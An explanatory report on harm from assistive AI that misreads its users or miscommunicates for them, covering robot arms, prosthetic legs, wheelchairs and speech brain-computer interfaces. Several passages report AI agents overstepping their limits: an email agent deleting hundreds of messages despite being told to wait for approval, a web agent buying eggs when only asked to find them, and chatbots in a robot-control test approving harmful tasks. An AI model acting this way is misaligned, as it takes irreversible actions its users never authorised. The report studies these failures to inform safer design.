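# Harm from assistive AI that misreads its user or miscommunicates

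## What assistive AI does and where it can go wrong

Assistive AI is AI that acts, communicates or perceives on behalf of a person, who may or may not have a disability. Examples include a robot arm that lifts a drink for someone with paralysed hands and a program that books a restaurant table for someone who could have booked it herself. The term combines two older ones, "assistive technology" and "AI assistant". The World Health Organization counts anything that helps to "maintain or improve an individual's functioning and independence" as assistive technology, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies that standard to AI systems for all kinds of users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a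 user in line with the user's expectations.

In this definition, "function" refers to what a system is for, rather than what it manages to do. An assistant that sends an email against its user's expectations is therefore still an assistant, and Gabriel and colleagues can call the email a malfunction. Assistive AI in the wider sense is also defined by what it is for, but it doesn't have to use language, since many assistive devices take their commands from a joystick, a puff of breath or brain activity.

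### Four ordinary cases

People with little use of their arms can have a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair. They typically control it with a joystick, one axis and one mode at a time. To pick up a cup, they steer the gripper along each axis, switch modes to turn the wrist, then switch again to close the gripper. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a prototype that takes spoken requests instead. Such arms are physically assistive robots, a class that *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) defines by physical interaction. Socially assistive robots help through company or encouragement.

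A speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) turns brain activity linked to attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. He used a speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours to talk with his family and keep a full-time job.

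An image describer identifies things its user can't see. A blind person points a phone at a letter or a medicine box, asks what it is, and hears an answer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) mentions a related tool with a harder task, an agent that helps a blind user navigate busy staircases.

In the last case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, used the open-source agent OpenClaw on her inbox. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. Instead, it trashed and archived hundreds of messages.

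### From signal to effect

In all four cases, the user gives a signal, the system infers an intention from it and selects an action or some words, and these have an effect.

VoiceGuard logs its intermediate steps, which makes the chain easy to follow. The user says a wake phrase and then "bring the cup up so I can drink". A language model that works on raw audio turns the sentence into a short form with fixed fields, which list the cup as the target and a position at the mouth as the destination. A rule-based program then checks the form. For example, it rejects a task if the arm has no trained routine for it or if the camera cannot see the target. It also limits speed and reach. A second model, which maps camera images to movements, drives the arm only after these checks. A spoken "stop" goes straight to the arm's controller.

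| Case | Signal | Inferred intention | Action or words | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair-mounted arm | A spoken request or joystick push | Cup to the mouth | The arm grasps and lifts | The user drinks |
| Speech BCI | Neural activity during attempted speech | To say a particular sentence | Text, with or without a synthetic voice | Listeners take the words as the user's own |
| Image describer | A photograph and a question | To learn what the object is | A spoken description | The user acts on the description |
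| Email agent | A typed instruction | Which messages to handle, and how far to go | A list of suggestions, or deletions | The inbox changes, or stays as it was |

At the second link, the system can misread the user's intent and pursue a goal the user did not have. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The purchase went smoothly, but the agent had treated a request to find eggs as an order to buy them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the purchase among 695 incidents from two public databases.

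Short requests are prone to this kind of error. "Bring that" doesn't name an object, so VoiceGuard asks the user to name it. When the first author spoke 60 requests and remarks to the prototype, some of them ambiguous or meant for somebody else, it handled 55 correctly. Xiao and Cossovich call the test preliminary, and a study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review. Half of the 87 papers reviewed by Nanavati and colleagues involved no participants with disabilities, so success rates from this field are weak evidence of how well such systems understand the people who will depend on them.

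Yue's inbox shows a less obvious route to the same error. Her instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session in order to continue, and the compressed record no longer contained the order to wait. As The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* tells it, the agent fell back on what remained of the task, which was cleaning the inbox. The signal had been clear, then, and the misreading began when part of it dropped out of memory. (The diagnosis is Yue's own.)

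A system can also misread intent by acting on something that was never a request. The microphone of a voice-controlled arm picks up a carer's remarks as easily as the user's. In Portland, an Amazon Alexa recorded a private conversation between a woman and her husband and sent it to one of his employees. The couple found out when the employee told them.

Speech BCIs can pick up words that a user only thinks, because thinking a word and trying to say it produce similar activity in the motor cortex. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested decoders trained only on attempted speech on sentences that three participants imagined. Accuracy was above chance for all three. Open-ended thoughts were much harder to decode. When the team asked participants to think about a favourite film quotation and similar things, even a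 decoder trained on inner speech produced mostly gibberish. The team also trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, with high accuracy.

Wrong content enters at the third link, when the system has the right goal but says, writes or reports something false or unintended. An image describer may correctly identify that its user wants to know which medicine is in the box, but name the wrong one. The man in the study by Card and colleagues rated 53.3% of his 183,060 decoded sentences as exactly right on the first attempt. One sentence he rated only "mostly correct" was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

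Misreading a user and miscommunicating for them can overlap, since a decoder that outputs the wrong word has in a sense misread the word the user meant. It helps to ask whether the system was performing the task the user wanted. A speech BCI miscommunicates when it garbles a sentence the user was trying to say, and it misreads the user when it voices a passing thought they didn't mean to say aloud.

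### How a system estimates what the user wants

Intent inference means estimating what the user wants from a limited or noisy signal. The signal is often very limited. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that can move in seven independent ways while its user's joystick moves in two. Brain signals recorded through the scalp are a worse signal, according to *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots* (2025), because some users find it hard to produce a consistent pattern and the skull and skin add noise.

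Many designers therefore treat the user's goal as something to which a system can only assign probabilities, and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal)

P means "probability" and the vertical bar means "given". The goal is one thing the user might want, such as the cup, and the signal is what the sensors recorded. The prior, P(goal), is how probable that goal was before the signal arrived. The likelihood, P(signal | goal), is how probable this signal would be if the user wanted that goal. The posterior, P(goal | signal), is how probable the goal is after the system takes the signal into account. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to one.

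The likelihood has to come from some model of how people behave. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) assumes that a user steers more or less efficiently towards what she wants, so the probability of a series of joystick movements falls exponentially as its cost rises. A push that would be a detour on the way to the cup therefore makes the cup a less likely goal. The method uses only the user's inputs as evidence, not the arm's movements. Otherwise, once the arm began to drift towards the cup, the system would count that drift as evidence that the user wanted the cup and become steadily more confident in its first guess.

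The prior can come from habit, the surroundings or a trained model. In *Assistron* (2026), a general-purpose robot model supplies the prior over movements, and the user's joystick command serves as a measurement of the movement she intended. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that the robot considers only a list of plausible goals. A goal missing from the list has in effect a prior of zero, so its estimated probability stays at zero however long the user pushes towards it.

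An invented example shows how a sound calculation can still misread someone. A user with a tremor reaches for her pills. She usually wants the cup, so the system starts with a prior of 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the pills. Her joystick movement points towards the pills, but shakily. The system gives that movement a likelihood of 0.3 if she wants the cup and 0.7 if she wants the pills. (These two figures answer different questions, and it is a coincidence that they add up to one.)

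Cup: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Pills: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The sum is 0.38, so the posterior is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, for the cup and about 0.37 for the pills. The system therefore chooses the cup, although the signal favoured the pills by more than two to one.

The arithmetic is correct. The prior favoured the cup by four to one, so a signal has to favour the pills by more than that to overturn it. If the same user had a steady hand, and her movement had likelihoods of 0.1 for the cup and 0.9 for the pills, the products would be 0.08 and 0.18, and the pills would be more probable, with a posterior of about 0.69. A second push as shaky as the first would also be enough, provided the tremor disturbed the two pushes independently. The products would then be 0.072 and 0.098, giving the pills a posterior of 0.58. The tremor does harm by making the signal less informative, so that the system's inference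 depends more on her habits.

Designers can model how a user's impairment distorts their input. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) distinguish the physical action a user intended from the one the interface measured, and learn how each user's input tends to be distorted. This should help most when the distortion follows a pattern. With pure shaking, the model can do little more than estimate how unreliable the signal is.

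The formula produces a set of probabilities. It does not determine whether an assistive arm should act on a probability of 0.63, ask the user, or combine its own plan with her command (shared control).

### Harm, autonomy and vulnerability

An error becomes a harm only when it leaves a person worse off in body, mind, relationships, property or control over their life. If a robotic arm misreads its user and starts reaching for a cup, but she stops it, she loses only a few seconds. The definition covers so much because assistance has a broad purpose. London and Heidari hold that a system assists people only if it helps them advance their own plans and well-being while respecting their basic rights, and they count unjustified paternalism and domination among the ways a system can fail to do this. On their view, a system also harms its user if it keeps her safe and fed but overrules her about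 everything.

To judge whether an assistive system has left its user worse off, it is fairer to include the help she would otherwise have arranged in the comparison. Suppose she sends her carer home because a robotic arm can fetch her pills, and the arm brings a cup instead. She is no worse off than if the arm had done nothing, but she lacks the pills her carer could have brought. Comparing her situation only with one in which the system did nothing is too lenient because it misses this harm.

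How far an error can go before anyone can catch it depends on the system's autonomy, meaning how much it does between points where the user is involved. An email agent may ask the user to approve each deletion, or it may work through ten thousand messages alone. Wang and colleagues note that autonomy depends on how people deploy a model, and that the same model on the same task can fail differently in different configurations. They coded 453 of their incidents as low autonomy, with the user involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high. These counts cover only incidents that reached the public record, so they cannot show which setting is more dangerous in use.

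Vulnerability here means any feature of a person or situation that makes an error more likely, harder to contest or more damaging. The tremor made an error more likely. An error is harder to contest for someone who cannot push a robot arm away, and more damaging if the pills are urgent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, instead measures how far a user's capacity for autonomy is compromised, and places a person who has managed diabetes for 15 years at the lowest level, "none". By that standard, a paralysed man with a job and a supportive family might not count as vulnerable, even though he cannot get out of the way of a wheelchair-mounted arm. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) is closer to the definition used here. It treats vulnerability as a feature of situations, which may be physical, emotional, cognitive, relational or a matter of autonomy, and it does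 not require the user to have a diagnosis.

There are two disputes about these errors. The first is whether physical movement is what makes them dangerous. An arm that misreads its user can injure someone who can't move away, while a caption or email can't physically injure anyone. But a false sentence in a person's own voice, or the wrong name for a medicine, may end a friendship or damage the person's health even though no machine has moved. The second dispute is who should decide when the system and the user seem to differ, as they do over the cup and the pills. A designer can make the arm follow its estimate of what the user wants or follow the joystick, and users have mixed feelings about which is better. Participants finished their tasks faster and with less effort on the controls when they used the method that Javdani and colleagues proposed than when they used a simpler one. They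 still tended to prefer the simpler one, and explained that they were weighing speed against control.

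## The case that physical movement makes misreading most dangerous

People who work on robot safety tend to treat a wrong movement as a different kind of error from a wrong sentence. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems that can act physically carry risks that purely digital ones do not.

The argument for this view starts with the force these machines need. A machine strong enough to hold up a person can also break her leg, and a weaker one would be no use to her. It acts on a mistake within a fraction of a second, before the user can object or a carer can reach her, and the injury may be permanent. Nobody can catch a badly timed bend of the knee beforehand, as they could catch an error in a drafted email.

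Assistive devices make this worse because the user is so close to them. A factory can protect its workers by fencing off its robots, but a prosthetic leg has to be attached to its wearer.

### A leg in the wrong walking mode

A powered above-knee prosthesis has a motor at the knee, and the knee has to behave differently on flat ground, ramps and stairs. A common design makes the motor imitate a spring and a damper:

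τ = k(θ₀ − θ) − bω

Here τ is the torque at the knee, θ is the knee's angle and ω is how fast that angle is changing. Each walking mode has its own settings for the stiffness k, the resting angle θ₀ and the damping b in each part of the step. To choose a mode, the leg reads signals such as the electrical activity of the thigh muscles and the forces in the leg. If it misreads them, it loads the settings for the wrong activity and carries out that activity correctly.

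Suppose a man with a prosthetic leg reaches the top of a staircase and the leg stays in its mode for level ground. He puts the prosthetic foot on the first step down, expecting the knee to yield slowly, but it resists too much or too little. He has well under a second to catch himself, and a fall could break his hip or injure his head. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* reports that errors at such transitions are much more frequent than errors in the middle of an activity and more likely to cause injury. The leg also has to select the right mode early. For a change from level ground to stairs, *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* puts the critical moment at the start of the swing phase, when the foot leaves the ground.

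Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang deliberately caused these errors to measure their effects. Five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees walked on a powered prosthesis that the team had programmed to select the wrong mode, according to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014). The team varied the type of error, its duration and when in the step it occurred, then measured the walkers' balance and asked how stable they felt.

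Some errors were too slight for the walkers to notice, but errors were more noticeable when they lasted longer or came while the leg was bearing weight. Errors were more likely to disturb balance when they greatly changed the knee's mechanical work, which is the energy the knee puts into the step or takes out of it. This is calculated by multiplying torque by the knee's angular velocity and adding up the result over time. The team called errors that disturbed balance "critical errors" and proposed judging recognition software by them.

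In *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment with seven above-knee amputees. They created each fault by taking the difference between a prosthetic leg's settings for level ground and for a ramp, scaling it, and adding it to the level-ground settings for 200 milliseconds. They chose this kind of fault because a leg that detects its user's intent unreliably can produce similar ones. The participants wore a harness, walked along an eight-metre walkway, and rated each fault when they reached the end.

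Participants rated about 1,100 faults in total. They called 202 of them "large", which meant serious instability and a difficult recovery, and another 350 "medium". These figures don't show how often a leg in everyday use would unbalance its wearer, because the researchers chose the strength of the faults for each person in advance. They aimed for two thirds of the faults to feel medium or large, but only about half did. The same fault could feel serious on one walk and slight on another, which Naseri and colleagues attribute partly to the participants' quick reactions and changing ways of recovering. Because the participants wore a harness, it is unclear how many of these faults would have ended in a fall on a pavement.

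Together, the two experiments make an accuracy figure hard to interpret on its own. The below-knee system in *Simultaneous Locomotion Mode Classification and Continuous Gait Phase Estimation for Transtibial Prostheses* (2024) was right 99.1% of the time when able-bodied people walked steadily. Its only mistakes were confusing walking speeds that differed by 0.2 metres per second, which is probably harmless. A system that was right 99.9% of the time could be more dangerous if its errors came at the top of the stairs. With one error per thousand steps, a person who takes 3,000 steps a day on the prosthetic side would experience an average of three errors a day.

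*Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, a review, warns that a wrong mode can at worst cause a "catastrophic loss of balance", and suggests that this is why many commercial devices leave the user to switch modes by hand. According to *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, some commercial legs have no separate mode for ramps because walking up a ramp is so similar at the start to walking on level ground.

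### A wheelchair at the kerb and a fork at the mouth

A prosthetic leg is unusual because its user stands on it. Two invented cases, with round numbers, show how a misreading could also injure a seated user.

A woman drives a powered wheelchair along a pavement. The chair combines her joystick movements with an estimate of where she is going, and it has learned that she usually crosses the road at the next dropped kerb. Today she wants to go straight on. A spasm pushes the joystick towards the road, and the chair turns that way because it interprets the push as an intention to cross.

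She and the chair together weigh 180 kilograms and are moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. Their kinetic energy is about 200 joules, roughly that of a 20-kilogram sack dropped from one metre. If she needs a second to notice the turn and push back, the chair travels 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared adds 0.75 metres. Those 2.25 metres could put her in the path of a car or tip her off the kerb. Indoors, the same turn could crush her foot against a door frame, and a person with no feeling in her legs might not notice the injury until later.

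A second may also be optimistic, because the joystick is her only way to object. If the chair has learned to discount her jerky pushes as tremor, it may also discount the one she makes to stop it.

In the other case, a robot arm feeds a man who can't move his arms. A camera watches his face, and the arm treats an open mouth as a request for the next bite. He opens his mouth to answer a question. The fork is 10 centimetres away and moves at 10 centimetres per second, so he has one second to close his mouth or turn his head. If he does neither, the tines can cut his gums or palate even at low force, because they concentrate it on a few small points. If he also hasn't finished his last mouthful, he could choke, which would be worse.

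The arm can also make the opposite mistake. If it takes his closing lips as the end of the bite, it may pull the fork out while he still has it between his teeth. If it takes a turn of his head as a refusal, it may freeze with the fork in his mouth. Even if the arm accepted a spoken "stop", that would help little because he can't speak clearly around a fork. A cough could then throw his head forward onto the tines, even with the arm still.

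### What the injury records contain

Few recorded injuries can be traced to a device that misread its user. The records contain many mechanical failures, which are easy to confuse with misreading. In a mechanical failure, a part, a battery or a program breaks down and the device moves wrongly whatever the user wanted. A device can misread its user's intent even when nothing in it has broken.

The best evidence comes from exoskeletons, which are motorised frames worn around the legs. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* covers 87 studies, only one of which reported falls, involving three patients. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* apparently describes the same falls in more detail. Two participants fell a total of three times because of "mechanical programming errors", and the third fell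 more than ten times because specialised crutches malfunctioned. An overhead tether caught them. The two reviews differ on which patient's fall had which cause, but neither attributes any fall to the device misreading its user.

Exoskeleton fractures have been rare, and they have mostly raised questions about the strength of users' bones. In a trial with paralysed veterans, *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* recorded 11 fractures, two of them related to the exoskeleton. Both happened without a fall, when a participant first stood and stepped in the device, and X-rays suggested that the heel bones might already have been broken. The researchers then added foot X-rays to their screening and saw no more device-related fractures. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* describes a participant who broke both heel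 bones after three sessions. The suspected causes were fragile bone and the force of each heel strike. These cases support the claim that machines with enough force can injure people, but they don't show harm from misreading, because the exoskeletons were walking when their users wanted to walk.

Most other harm was minor. In the 242 sessions of *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, assessors counted 81 adverse events, mainly skin damage and pain, and attributed eight to the exoskeleton. Nobody fell or broke a bone. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* compared the same exoskeleton with passive leg braces, which have no motor and infer nothing. It reported 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, over 100 sessions each. The trial is too small to prove that the powered device is safer, but a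 person who gives up a machine that might misread her still takes on the risks of whatever replaces it. *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* describes powered knees that can make up for some of the deficits of passive prosthetic knees by giving more support and helping to swing the leg.

These numbers don't show that misreading is harmless. In the studies with falls and in many others, a therapist or a tether was ready to catch the user. Many exoskeletons also step when the user presses a button or shifts her weight, so they have little to misread. Reporting is also poor, with only 36 of the 87 studies in the exoskeleton review giving any information about adverse effects. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* found that reporting varied similarly among 38 studies of stroke patients, although most of them reported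 no serious device-related events.

Official risk categories also hide misreadings. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists nine risks of exoskeletons identified by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They include falls, "use error" and malfunctions that lead to unintended movement or stopping. No category covers a device that works as designed but misreads its user, so a clinic that reported such an event would have to call it a malfunction, a user's mistake or a fall. A search of the FDA's incident database, MAUDE, and the published literature, summarised in *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, found exoskeleton malfunctions, skin and tissue damage and two fractures. A misreading leaves no broken part, so an investigator would struggle to recognise one without a log of what the device inferred.

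For wheelchairs and feeding arms, the case is based more on mechanics than on injury counts. Most powered wheelchairs on the market follow the joystick directly, so their accidents provide little evidence about devices that infer what their users want. Feeding arms that infer when a person wants to eat are still mostly research devices, and people use them with an experimenter close by.

### Limiting force, and the trouble with stopping

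Engineers have long limited the force or speed of robots so that unexpected movements can't do much damage. In industry, these limits let people work beside a robot without a fence. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the guidance on such collaborative robots used to be a separate document and is now part of the revised industrial standard ISO 10218.

This works well for a feeding arm, which lifts only a fork and some food. It can have weak motors, a soft utensil and a joint that gives way when the user pushes against it with his head. A speed limit of 0.75 metres per second would also help with the woman's wheelchair. With the same reaction time and brakes, it would stop after about 0.94 metres instead of 2.25. But she would be exposed to traffic for twice as long when crossing a road.

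The method fails for prosthetic legs because the knee has to support its wearer, and a limit low enough to make every error harmless would also let him fall. Huang's team looked for ways to limit the change in mechanical work instead, which would let the leg keep its full strength and prevent only the sudden additions or losses of energy that upset balance. The study of switching times takes the same approach. It proposes estimating how much a change of mode would alter the knee's work at a given moment, and comparing that change with the range users can tolerate.

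Designers can also avoid modes by using direct control, in which the wearer's muscle signals drive the joint continuously and the leg does not have to classify the wearer's activity. The drawback, according to *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, is that the wearer's own motor system then has to correct the errors.

When a limit fails, the usual fallback is to stop, but stopping can be dangerous when a device is supporting or carrying its user. The FDA's list gives both "device stoppage" and "unintended movement" as examples of the same risk. Cutting the power is sensible for an industrial arm, because a motionless arm does little harm, but an exoskeleton that stops while its user is halfway out of a chair leaves her in a position she can't hold. If a leg locks in mid-swing, the toe may catch the ground, and if it goes limp under load, the knee buckles. A wheelchair may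 stop on a level crossing because it can't determine what its driver wants.

A stop therefore has to suit the device and the moment. Some prosthetic knees with a microprocessor increase their damping when they detect a stumble, so the knee bends more slowly and gives the wearer some support without locking. To react like this to its own mistakes, a leg would need a sign that something has gone wrong. Naseri and colleagues compared several possible signs and found two that matched what most of their participants felt: the angular momentum of the thigh and shank around the knee, and the way pressure moved from heel to toe under the prosthetic foot. Wearable sensors can measure both during a step. For the feeding arm, backing out the way it came is usually better than freezing, unless the man has his teeth closed on the fork.

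ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), might seem to settle these matters. The edition in force is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the formal approval stage in July 2025, and in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft that would replace the 2014 text. The new edition sets safety requirements according to the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. It also adds material on functional safety, meaning whether protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed.

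The standard covers less than its subject suggests. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots only in non-medical applications, and the new edition also excludes medical uses, so neither covers prostheses and exoskeletons that a clinic supplies as medical devices. The draft ISO circulated in 2024, *Robotics* (2024), also contained no requirements for transporting people. The standard fits a household robot that fetches a drink better than it fits most machines that hold, carry or feed a disabled person, but the argument from physical force rests mainly on those machines.

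### Robots that judge commands with a language model

Newer robots can take requests in ordinary language and use a language model to decide what to do. In a 2025 paper in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, Azeem and colleagues tested whether such models would refuse a harmful request. They used four chatbots available in December 2023: ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, Microsoft's CoPilot, Google's Gemini, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. A text prompt told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of its surroundings. The chatbot then had to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable and estimate how feasible they were, but no robot carried them out.

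The list included 31 harmful tasks, among them theft, blackmail and poisoning, as well as everyday ones such as making coffee. HuggingChat rated ten of the harmful tasks acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and CoPilot one. The only harmful task that all four rated acceptable was taking a person's mobility aid away and putting it in a corner.

The wording probably matters here, because the chatbots were better at rejecting a task when the prompt named the harm than when it described the movements involved. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Moving a wheelchair into a corner resembles tidying up when the prompt describes only the movement.

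Moving the wheelchair may just be tidying up, since a woman who has gone to bed may well want it out of the way. Azeem and colleagues accept that context can change whether a task is harmful, but they count this one as a failure because the prompt didn't say the owner had given permission. They call a model unsafe if it approves even one harmful task, which is a strict standard. It seems right to require permission before a robot takes away somebody's means of moving. Asking for permission would have been the sensible response, but the rating scale offered only "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

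The study tests judgement about commands more than intent inference. The chatbots received each command in clear text, with no tremor or background noise to decode, and their mistake was approving it. The results still matter for misreading because good judgement can stop a robot from acting on a command it has misread. If a robot hears "put that away" and wrongly concludes that "that" is the wheelchair, a model with good judgement would hesitate to move it, but the chatbots of 2023 might not have. Each prompt ran only once per condition and much newer models have since replaced all four, so the counts don't show how often a current robot would make the same mistake.

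Force and speed limits would not help with this task. A robot could roll the wheelchair into the corner slowly and gently, without touching anyone, and still leave the wheelchair's owner unable to get out of bed.

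## The case that speaking wrongly for someone can be as harmful

Unlike a robot that tidies away a wheelchair, a speech BCI makes mistakes only in words. The case for taking those mistakes as seriously as a fall begins with how readily listeners believe them. If a woman says that she is in pain, or that she wants her visitors to leave, listeners normally believe her because she is the authority on her own mind. They are likely to give the same trust to a false sentence that a device produces in her voice.

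Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, review the argument that a device's errors in speaking for its user challenge the user's "first-person authority". To take an invented example, a woman who speaks through a brain-computer interface has quarrelled with her sister. Her brother offers to carry a message, and she tries to say "I can't forget her". The device outputs "I can't forgive her" in a voice modelled on her own. The sentence is fluent and fits the quarrel, so her brother has no reason to doubt it and passes it on.

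The same error could occur in a hospital. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that if a language model has shaped a patient's answer, her doctors may have to ask whether that answer counts as informed consent. In a decision about life-sustaining treatment, one wrong sentence could end the life of someone who wanted to go on living. Some researchers also propose using speech BCIs to assess whether people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, are able to consent at all. A language model could distort that assessment by turning a confused answer into a coherent one.

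Testimony is vulnerable for a similar reason. A patient might name the carer who hurt her, and the decoder might replace an unusual surname with a common one. (Something like this has happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies a disabled person's hand at a keyboard and may unknowingly write the message.)

The device might also change the user's own opinions. People often find out what they think by hearing themselves say it. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that a speech BCI could in effect suggest content that the user experiences as her own, and that she may then decide she agrees with it. Wording also matters to identity. In interviews that van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe, potential users wanted a language model that would let them talk to the people they love in familiar ways, though some feared that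 a personalised model might "reveal too much".

These arguments rest more on reasoning about conversation than on recorded incidents. They are plausible only if decoders produce fluent but wrong sentences, which is likely given how decoders work.

### How a fluent wrong sentence wins

Casey Harrell, whose home use Card and colleagues followed, has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. While he tries to speak, a neural network receives the brain activity they record. Every 80 milliseconds, it outputs a probability for silence and for each of 39 English phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words turns these probabilities into text, which appears on a screen as he goes along.

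When he stops, the software processes the whole sentence again. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, it lists the 100 most likely word sequences, and a large language model then rescores them to choose the best. With the newest decoder, this final stage typically takes 1.8 seconds.

A simplified version of the scoring looks like this:

score = log P(signal | words) + 0.5 log P(words)

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, except that the designer multiplies the log prior, which comes from the language model, by a weight (here 0.5) to set how much it counts. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero.

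Here are some invented figures for the woman and her sister:

"I can't forget her": −10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −16

"I can't forgive her": −11 + 0.5 × (−8) = −15

The system chooses the wrong sentence because the language model outweighs the neural signal. If the scores are natural logarithms, the signal favours the sentence she intended by about 2.7 to one. The language model favours the other by about 55 to one, which the weight of 0.5 reduces to about 7.4 to one. Context can produce a gap like this. Harrell's system feeds his recent sentences into the language model, so a conversation about a quarrel makes "forgive" more probable.

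A designer could lower the weight to 0.2, where the intended sentence scores −12.4 and ranks above the other, which scores −12.6. But the list will also contain nonsense. Suppose "I can't fork at her" fits the signal slightly better than either sentence, at −9, but scores −20 as English. At a weight of 0.5 it comes last with −19, but at 0.1 it scores −11 and ranks above the intended sentence, which scores −11.2.

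Lowering the weight therefore replaces one kind of error with another. Nonsense is frustrating, but the brother would know that something had gone wrong and ask her to repeat it. A language model removes many of these errors but leaves some that he can't notice. It may still be worth using. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite the reply that language models bring users much closer to saying what they intend, because decoding from neural activity alone is still poor.

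Harrell's remarks suggest when the decoder is most likely to be wrong. He told Card and colleagues that he thought most of his completely wrong sentences came from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word". Exact words are often uncommon, and a language model gives uncommon words low scores. He also said the decoder works much better when it has more context than a sentence of about three words or less provides. This is a problem for medical consent, because the natural answer to a doctor's question may be "yes" or "no". A doctor could ask for the answer in a full sentence, or check it by having the patient look at one of two buttons.

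### Deciding whether to speak, and how

Maslen and Rainey distinguish two kinds of control a user might have over a speech BCI. Executory control is control over whether and when to speak, including what to set in motion. Guidance control is control over how the speech unfolds once it has begun. The woman in the example had executory control, because she wanted to speak and chose when, but the language model overrode her guidance.

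They argue that guidance matters more for speech than for movement, because movement is mostly a means to an end, while speech also expresses the person. A person crossing a room in a brain-controlled wheelchair usually cares about reaching the other side, and may be glad to let the chair steer around a table. Someone consoling a friend is unlikely to feel the same about a device that chooses her words.

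Errors in speech are harder to define than errors in movement. Someone reaching for a cup knows what success would look like, but someone starting a sentence often has only what Maslen and Rainey call a "hazy intention", such as to agree or to object, and finds the words as she speaks. She may have no finished sentence in mind to compare with the output. A decoder can be technically accurate, in that each stage of processing correctly represents the one before, and still leave it unclear whether the output is what she meant.

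Their solution is to ask whether the user owns the sentence. She owns it if, on reflection and knowing that the device influenced it, she would endorse it as fitting her character or could give other reasons for standing by it. A word-for-word match with her thoughts is neither necessary nor sufficient. She could disown an intrusive thought that the device voiced exactly, and she could own a sentence that it finished better than she would have, as when people say "you took the words out of my mouth".

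Ownership is also different from responsibility. A user who knows that her device sometimes goes wrong, and uses it in a delicate conversation anyway, may be to blame for letting it produce a hurtful remark, but not for what the remark said. (Who is legally responsible is another matter.)

The definition fits the quarrel well, because the woman would reject "I can't forgive her" at once. It is less convincing when the device has influenced what the user thinks. People are good at finding reasons for things they have already said, so a user might endorse a machine's suggestion and defend it fluently even though she would never have arrived at it alone. Listeners can't apply the definition either, because it depends on what the user would say after reflecting. Maslen and Rainey accept that anyone verifying a patient's wishes for an important decision may need a stricter standard.

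Maslen and Rainey also expected speech BCIs to produce continuous speech with no draft, so they recommended a veto command that would stop a sentence partway through. Harrell's system works more like texting, where a person sees a draft and can catch a bad prediction before pressing "send". He sees the words, can correct them, and then chooses whether to have the computer read them out. This weakens much of the worry about a false sentence in the user's voice.

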